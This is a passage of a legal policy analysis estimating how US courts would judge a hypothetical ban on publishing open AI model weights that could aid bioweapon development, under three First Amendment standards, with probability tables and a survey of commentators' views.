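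The developer would begin with the Active Site trial, in which models did not clearly help novices finish the core laboratory tasks. It could also cite the Commerce Department, which exempted open weights from its January 2025 export rule and said, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, that the benefits of publishing them without a license "currently outweigh the risks". MacCarthy noted that the administration's voluntary safety review also apparently left out open models. The government could reply that the open models of early 2025 were much weaker and that Congress may disagree with an agency. But it would have some trouble explaining why open models were left out of even a voluntary review if publishing them was dangerous enough to ban.

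Other organizations would probably support the developer. EFF, which fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, argues that depriving the public of the best AI would threaten people's rights without making them safer. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) has warned against broad regulation of open models based on "speculative risks". Microsoft (2026) and the other signers of the industry letter on open weights point out that closed models can also be breached or misused. If thieves are likely to steal the weights anyway, the ban prevents less harm than the government claims.

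### Under Brown

The board decides which weights to ban by testing what people can learn about pathogens from a model, so a court would probably call the statute content-based and apply strict scrutiny. If the court followed Brown, any uncertainty about causation would count against the government.

The government's best evidence here is the trial in which biologists wrote better protocols with Mythos Preview. Writing a workable protocol is a step toward making a pathogen, so the trial arguably begins to supply the proof that Scalia found missing in Brown.

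The Active Site result weakens the government's case most. Under Brown, the government has to show that models help with laboratory work, and this trial, the largest done in a laboratory, did not show that. The result is too imprecise to show that models are useless there, but the developer does not have to prove that they are.

Even a court that accepted the causal claim might strike down the law because the government had less restrictive alternatives. Congress has still not required every DNA supplier to screen customers, and the government could hardly prove that screening would work less well than a ban without seriously trying it first.

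The government would have perhaps a 10 percent chance of winning. A judge might accept weaker proof to prevent a pandemic than the Court required in Brown, which concerned a fairly minor harm. This percentage and those that follow are rough judgments, since no court has decided such a case.

### Under Turner

The government would have a much better chance if it persuaded the court, as in the case about DVD-unlocking code, that the statute regulates what a model does rather than what it expresses. The court would then ask whether Congress drew a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

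Congress could rely on the assessments of people who have tested these models, especially Anthropic's judgment in September. Anthropic competes with open developers, which is a reason to doubt its judgment, but Congress may decide whom to believe. The Active Site trial weakens the case for the restriction much less under this standard, because its results are compatible with a doubling of the success rate and a reasonable legislator could conclude that the better models of 2026 help more than those of 2025.

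The most damaging gap is that the government has no measurement of how many people would attempt an attack after getting useful advice, or how many more would succeed because of one release. A similar gap led the Supreme Court to send Turner back to the lower court in 1994. The gap is more excusable here because nobody can produce examples of an attack that has not happened, and under Turner the government may rely on sound reasoning where data are unavailable.

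The statute also fits its purpose better than the Massachusetts buffer zones did. It applies to one model at a time and leaves hosted access alone, though the lack of compulsory DNA screening would still hurt. If the government has an 80 percent chance of persuading the court about the harm, and then a 75 percent chance of persuading it about the fit, its overall chance is

0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

It would therefore be slightly favored, but a court could easily send the case back for more evidence.

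### Under Humanitarian Law Project

A court that treated the statute as content-based could still give weight to the government's forecast, even outside terrorism cases. When the appeals court upheld the TikTok law, the Cato Institute's *Appeals Court Upholds Nationwide TikTok Ban or Sale Law* quoted an analysis that the government had shown that it had a compelling interest and had used the least restrictive means.

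The government's strongest point is that Congress and an expert federal body have reached the same conclusion about a security threat. The connection between good advice and a successful attack is missing, but Roberts allowed the government to fill this type of gap with informed judgment.

But no adversary in the record is comparable to the PKK or China. The developer would also be publishing independently, and Roberts left independent speech out of his holding. Many of the government's claims are technical ones that the developer can test, which weakens the case for deference.

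If a court extended the deference to this statute, the government would have about a 55 percent chance of winning. That estimate is the least certain of the three, because the Supreme Court has upheld a law this way only once.

| Standard | What helps the government most | What hurts it most | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown: proof of causation | Biologists wrote better protocols with a model | The largest laboratory trial found no clear effect | Government loses (10% chance of winning) | High |
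| Turner: reasonable inference from substantial evidence | Developers and experts who tested models judge them dangerous | No evidence of how much one release adds to the chance of an attack | Government narrowly favored (60%) | Moderate |
| Humanitarian Law Project: weight for security forecasts | Congress and a federal board agree on the threat | No identified adversary, and the speech is independent | Close to even (55%) | Low |

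These figures assume that the court has already chosen the standard. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it calls the statute content-neutral, and that if it does not, there is a one-in-three chance that it defers as in Humanitarian Law Project. The probabilities are then 30 percent for Turner, about 23 percent for Humanitarian Law Project and about 47 percent for Brown:

(0.30 × 0.60) + (0.23 × 0.55) + (0.47 × 0.10) ≈ 0.35

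The government would thus have roughly a one-in-three chance of winning. Much of its difficulty is that the court would likely apply Brown, so the government's lawyers would probably argue as hard about which standard applies as about the biology.

### Changing one fact at a time

The next table gives the government's rough chance of winning under each standard when only one fact about the case changes. Differences of five or ten points are too small to mean much.

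| Change | Brown | Turner | Humanitarian Law Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| A laboratory trial shows a large effect | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Classified evidence shows a planned attack | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| A state passes the law | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| The law delays release for six months | 25% | 75% | 65% |
| The president acts without findings by Congress | 5% | 25% | 30% |

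#### A large effect in the laboratory

Suppose researchers repeat the Active Site trial with 350 people per group and the newest models. In the internet group, 23 people finish (6.6 percent), compared with 115 in the model group (33 percent). The difference is about 26 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 21 to 32, so chance could not plausibly explain it. The restriction would then comfortably satisfy Turner, because Congress would have strong evidence for the step that is weakest now.

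The government would probably still lose under Brown. The trial would prove that models help people in a laboratory, but not that anyone would use this model in an attack, or that a ban would work better than screening DNA orders. When forecasters considered a fivefold effect like this one, their median estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak was only 0.7 percent.

The trial would also need a third group using the best open model, because the statute compares a new model with those people can already download. If 84 of 350 people in that group finished (24 percent), the new model would add only nine points to what was already available, and the developer would argue that the headline figure of 26 was mostly irrelevant.

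#### Evidence of a planned attack

If intelligence agencies learned that a particular group was preparing a biological attack, and was waiting for this model's weights because it had tried the available models without success, the record would include an adversary and a reason to think that the release would make the difference. It now lacks both. A court would also be much more likely to follow Humanitarian Law Project rather than Brown, which could matter more than any change within a single column of the table.

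If the intelligence showed only that the group wanted a biological weapon, the government would still have to explain what this model would add to the group's ability to build one. Since the U.S. Supreme Court avoided relying on classified evidence in the TikTok case, a cautious judge might look for a way to let a security-cleared lawyer for the developer challenge the intelligence.

A planned attack is also a better reason for a temporary order than for a permanent ban. If the police arrested the group a month later, the government would lose the most persuasive part of its case.

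#### A state law

If California passed the same statute, the state almost certainly could not claim the deference in Humanitarian Law Project, because states do not conduct foreign policy and have no intelligence agencies comparable to the federal ones. Brown itself concerned a state law. A switch from federal to state law matters less under Turner, since Texas won Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton with very little evidence, although it could rely on a long tradition of age checks.

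A state ban on publishing something online would also affect people throughout the country. The developer could therefore challenge it as a burden on interstate commerce, and Congress could override it.

#### A delay in place of a ban

A six-month delay would restrict much less speech than a permanent ban and could provide most of the benefit. In the earlier calculation, AI added 1,200 expected deaths a year, and releasing a model four to eight months ahead of an open competitor caused 400 to 800 deaths. If the competitor took four months, a six-month delay would prevent all 400. If it took eight, the delay would prevent

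1,200 × 6/12 = 600 deaths

out of 800. A permanent ban would prevent only 200 more. The deaths are an upper estimate, but the comparison between the two measures does not depend on their size. It does depend on when the competitor arrives.

This makes the delay easier to defend. It also weakens the case for a permanent ban, because the developer could propose a delay as the less restrictive alternative. Under Brown, the government would probably still lose because it could not prove causation. Six months is also a long time in this market, and the model might be nearly obsolete by the time the developer could publish it.

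The comparison would change if foreign developers stopped publishing their best models. According to a July column in Lawfare, China has promoted AI as a global public good, but this strategy is coming into conflict with the growing danger of capable open models. If China changed its policy, open models might fall further behind, and a permanent ban would accomplish more than a short delay.

#### An executive order

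If the president imposed the ban by executive order, the government would become more likely to lose than win under all three standards. Under Turner, courts defer most to Congress, and Roberts relied partly on congressional findings in Humanitarian Law Project. The order imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court had no comparable findings behind it, and the government lost in court.

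The president would also need a statute authorizing the order, and the main emergency-powers law exempts informational materials. A developer might therefore win before the court reached the First Amendment.

An agency could make up for some of this by testing the model carefully and publishing its reasons, because a court can't give much weight to a conclusion without knowing how the government reached it. The administration's review program, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system, is not an encouraging example because it is unpublished.

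### What commentators say about the evidence

*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Other commentators disagree about how narrow it is, partly because they would treat an uncertain forecast of misuse differently.

Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about a licensing law, even if a court calls it content-based. The government won Humanitarian Law Project without proving that either terrorist group was about to attack the United States, and they infer that a speculative future harm can be compelling. They compare an open model with the free training in that case, since both could ease a shortage of resources for dangerous people. They think biological weapons fit this argument well, but the idea of AI escaping human control may be too abstract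 for some judges.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) uses an analogy that explains how a release could cause harm but does not account for the difference between training a known terrorist group and publishing for everyone. The publisher describes the paper's analysis as a starting point.

They also suggest basing the government's safety tests on the frameworks that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use. This would help the government show that its threshold was not arbitrary, although a company's caution would not count as proof under Brown.

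Mark and Scher cite Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar (2015) to show that a restriction does not have to fit its purpose perfectly. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. The case helps the government more than Mark and Scher claim, because the Court accepted that a loss of public confidence in judges is hard to document. However, the rule was a much smaller burden than a ban on publishing model weights, since a candidate's campaign committee could still ask for the money.

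TechFreedom, a technology policy group, takes nearly the opposite view. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) writes about chatbots' answers, not weights, but his reasoning would apply to the statute. He sees fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics over new communications technology and cites the history in Brown. He also thinks the TikTok decision quickly became an embarrassment, so he probably wouldn't want courts to defer to another security forecast. However, most of the rules he discusses would stop chatbots from giving professional advice or befriending children, and a ban on weights raises a different concern.

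Barthold's point about causation is more useful. He observes that when a great many people use chatbots, some will die by suicide soon after using one, whether or not it contributed. Similarly, once most people who work in biology use AI, an attacker's chat history would not by itself show that a model had made the attack possible. Because even the first attack might not settle the argument about causation, controlled trials are more valuable.

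Barthold also cites reporting that chatbot safety improves so quickly that studies criticizing it soon go out of date. That is much less reassuring for downloaded weights, which the developer cannot update. Rapid progress also makes the Active Site result out of date, which favors the government.

Paradis does not think strict scrutiny always defeats a law in national-security cases, so his position is consistent with either Brown or Humanitarian Law Project. He would prefer lawmakers to target hazardous uses and capabilities. He thinks existing doctrine would support, for example, a law against AI systems generating instructions for making illegal drugs. The government could probably defend such a law with less evidence, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

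Rozenshtein would apply the intermediate test to the rare release that the First Amendment protects, and with it Turner's more forgiving approach to evidence. He also notes that most people use AI through hosted services and do not need the weights. A court that agreed would consider the statute's burden fairly small. Barthold relies on a 1959 case about a bookseller to argue that restrictions on an AI company also restrict what the public can read. Hosted access resolves much of that objection for ordinary users, but not for researchers and start-ups that need to alter a model.

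Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* favors safety laws but expressly declines to claim that every law regulating AI systems or their weights would be constitutional.

Vagle wants First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme. For the invented statute, the most important would be its short deadlines and the rule that the government must prove its case in court. These would force the board to test its evidence against the developer's experts while the model still mattered, but they would not establish how much proof a judge should require.
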